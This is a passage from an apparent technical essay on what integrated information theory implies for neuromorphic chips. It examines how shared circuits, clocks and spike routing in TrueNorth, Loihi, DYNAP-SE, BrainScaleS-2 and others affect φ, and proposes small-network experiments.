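The highest possible value for a single unit is 0.427. Analog neurons are noisy enough to avoid this problem, but digital event-driven circuits are usually as reliable as clocked ones. An engineer could also add physical noise to a clocked circuit.

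Shared circuits are a bigger problem for event-driven chips than clocking is. A TrueNorth core has one circuit for its 256 model neurons and stores each neuron's state as a record in memory, much as the 117-unit computer stores P, Q, R and S in registers. If neuron 12 excites neuron 80, the influence passes through the circuit they all share. The model neurons are therefore not separate physical units with their own connections, and the φ of the network they simulate doesn't carry over to the chip.

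Whole cores are separate, and spikes can travel between them in both directions. A system whose units were cores might have a positive φ, but its structure would reflect 4,096 cores instead of a million neurons. It would also need more integrated information than the smaller systems inside the cores. Tononi and Koch give an example in which five small complexes each have a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system they form has only 0.03, so only the small ones count under the exclusion rule.

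### What a shared clock does to φ

The theory treats anything outside a candidate system as a background condition. If we leave the clock outside, it can make many flip-flops change together without integrating them into one system, just as two lamps on the same timer go on and off together without affecting each other. The clock also doesn't remove any feedback that exists between the flip-flops.

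We could instead count the clock as one of the system's units. A free-running clock then reduces φ to zero, as in the 117-unit computer, because the other units never affect it. Loihi's barrier differs because each core helps determine when the next step begins, and the barrier in turn determines when each core continues. Fojtik and colleagues' chip also allows influence in both directions, since its circuits can delay a clock edge. In principle, these timing circuits could belong to an integrated system. But a barrier signals to each core only that the others have finished, so it passes very little information between them.

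A clock can also give a circuit a natural grain. Suppose the two copying flip-flops receive a clock edge at every eighth fine update:

| Interval | What each flip-flop depends on | Cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update, no clock edge | Its own last state | 0 |
| 8 updates | Its partner's earlier state | 0.69 |
| 16 updates | Its own earlier state | 0 |

Any window of eight updates contains exactly one clock edge. If the theory's conditions on larger units permit this grouping, the clock cycle is the best of the three intervals. A faster clock would shorten the interval in seconds without changing the values in the table.

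This grain need not match the time step of a simulated network, which may take a million clock cycles. Grouping those cycles together recovers that time step, but the simulated neurons still share circuits.

### Whether spiking neurons have their own timelines

*From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that neuromorphic hardware is more likely than graphics processors to have genuine causal integration. On a graphics processor, two parts of a language model may depend closely on each other in the algorithm, but the transistors that compute them take turns on a fixed schedule. The paper describes spiking chips as having no central clock, with each neuron on "its own continuous timeline" and in continuous causal contact with the system.

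This description does not fit many spiking chips. TrueNorth's neurons share a tick, as Loihi's do a time step. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also describes a commonly used neuron model whose state advances in numbered steps, although its synapses do work only when spikes arrive.

For φ, it also matters whether each neuron has its own circuit and whether each connection has its own physical path:

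| Design | Continuous timeline for each neuron | Circuit for each neuron | Path for each connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, Loihi | No | No | No |
| SpiNNaker | No | No | No |
| Speck | No, though events can come at any time | No | No |
| Clockless spike-counting chip | Only in the timing of events | Yes | Probably |
| DYNAP-SE | Yes | Yes | No |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes, in its analog neurons | Yes | No |

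The claim about timelines holds for DYNAP-SE and for BrainScaleS-2's analog neurons, but it doesn't show that either system is integrated. If someone configured DYNAP-SE as a feed-forward network, its neurons would change continuously, but none would affect the neurons that drive it. When neurons do affect each other, their spikes travel as addresses through shared arbiters and routing circuits. Marshall and colleagues say that neuromorphic architectures lack the bottlenecks of ordinary computers, but shared routing looks like a bottleneck too. It may be a milder one, because each neuron produces its own response.

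*From cacophony to hierarchy* makes a better argument, based on how the hardware handles memory. An ordinary computer constantly moves data between its memory and its processor, whereas a neuromorphic chip can combine the two. The paper's example is the memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can both store a connection's strength and carry its signal. A grid of memristors could give every connection its own physical path. This advantage comes from the wiring, so it would remain even if a clock controlled when signals entered the grid.

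The paper also considers how a system without neuromorphic hardware might be integrated when described in terms of larger modules. The modules would have to read and write a shared state. Disturbing one module would have to alter activity throughout the system, and cutting the main links would have to make the whole system lose coherence. A clocked machine could meet all these conditions but might still have a low φ, since the 117-unit computer also broke up at coarser grains.

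Nobody has done the calculation that would show what integrated information theory implies for a neuromorphic chip. Marshall and colleagues propose to model one, program it to simulate a small target system, and compare the integrated structures of the two. They mention BrainScaleS as a practical platform. The chip might have almost no integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches the target's.

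Researchers can derive a digital chip's table of transition probabilities from its design, but calculating φ from it requires a very large search. Even 117 two-state units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states, and Findlay and colleagues could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts. A chip with fewer bottlenecks would need more computation, so Marshall and colleagues want to test approximations on small networks whose exact φ they can calculate. Analog chips are even harder to analyse, because there is no agreed way to calculate φ for voltages that vary continuously. DYNAP-SE, the chip that best fits the claim about timelines, is among the hardest to test.

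A small digital network would be an easier place to start. Researchers could compare four versions, with or without a clock, and with either a separate circuit for each neuron or one circuit shared by all neurons. They would need to add the same noise to each version, so that reliability did not reduce φ to almost zero. If the reasoning here is right, sharing the circuit should lower φ much more than adding the clock.
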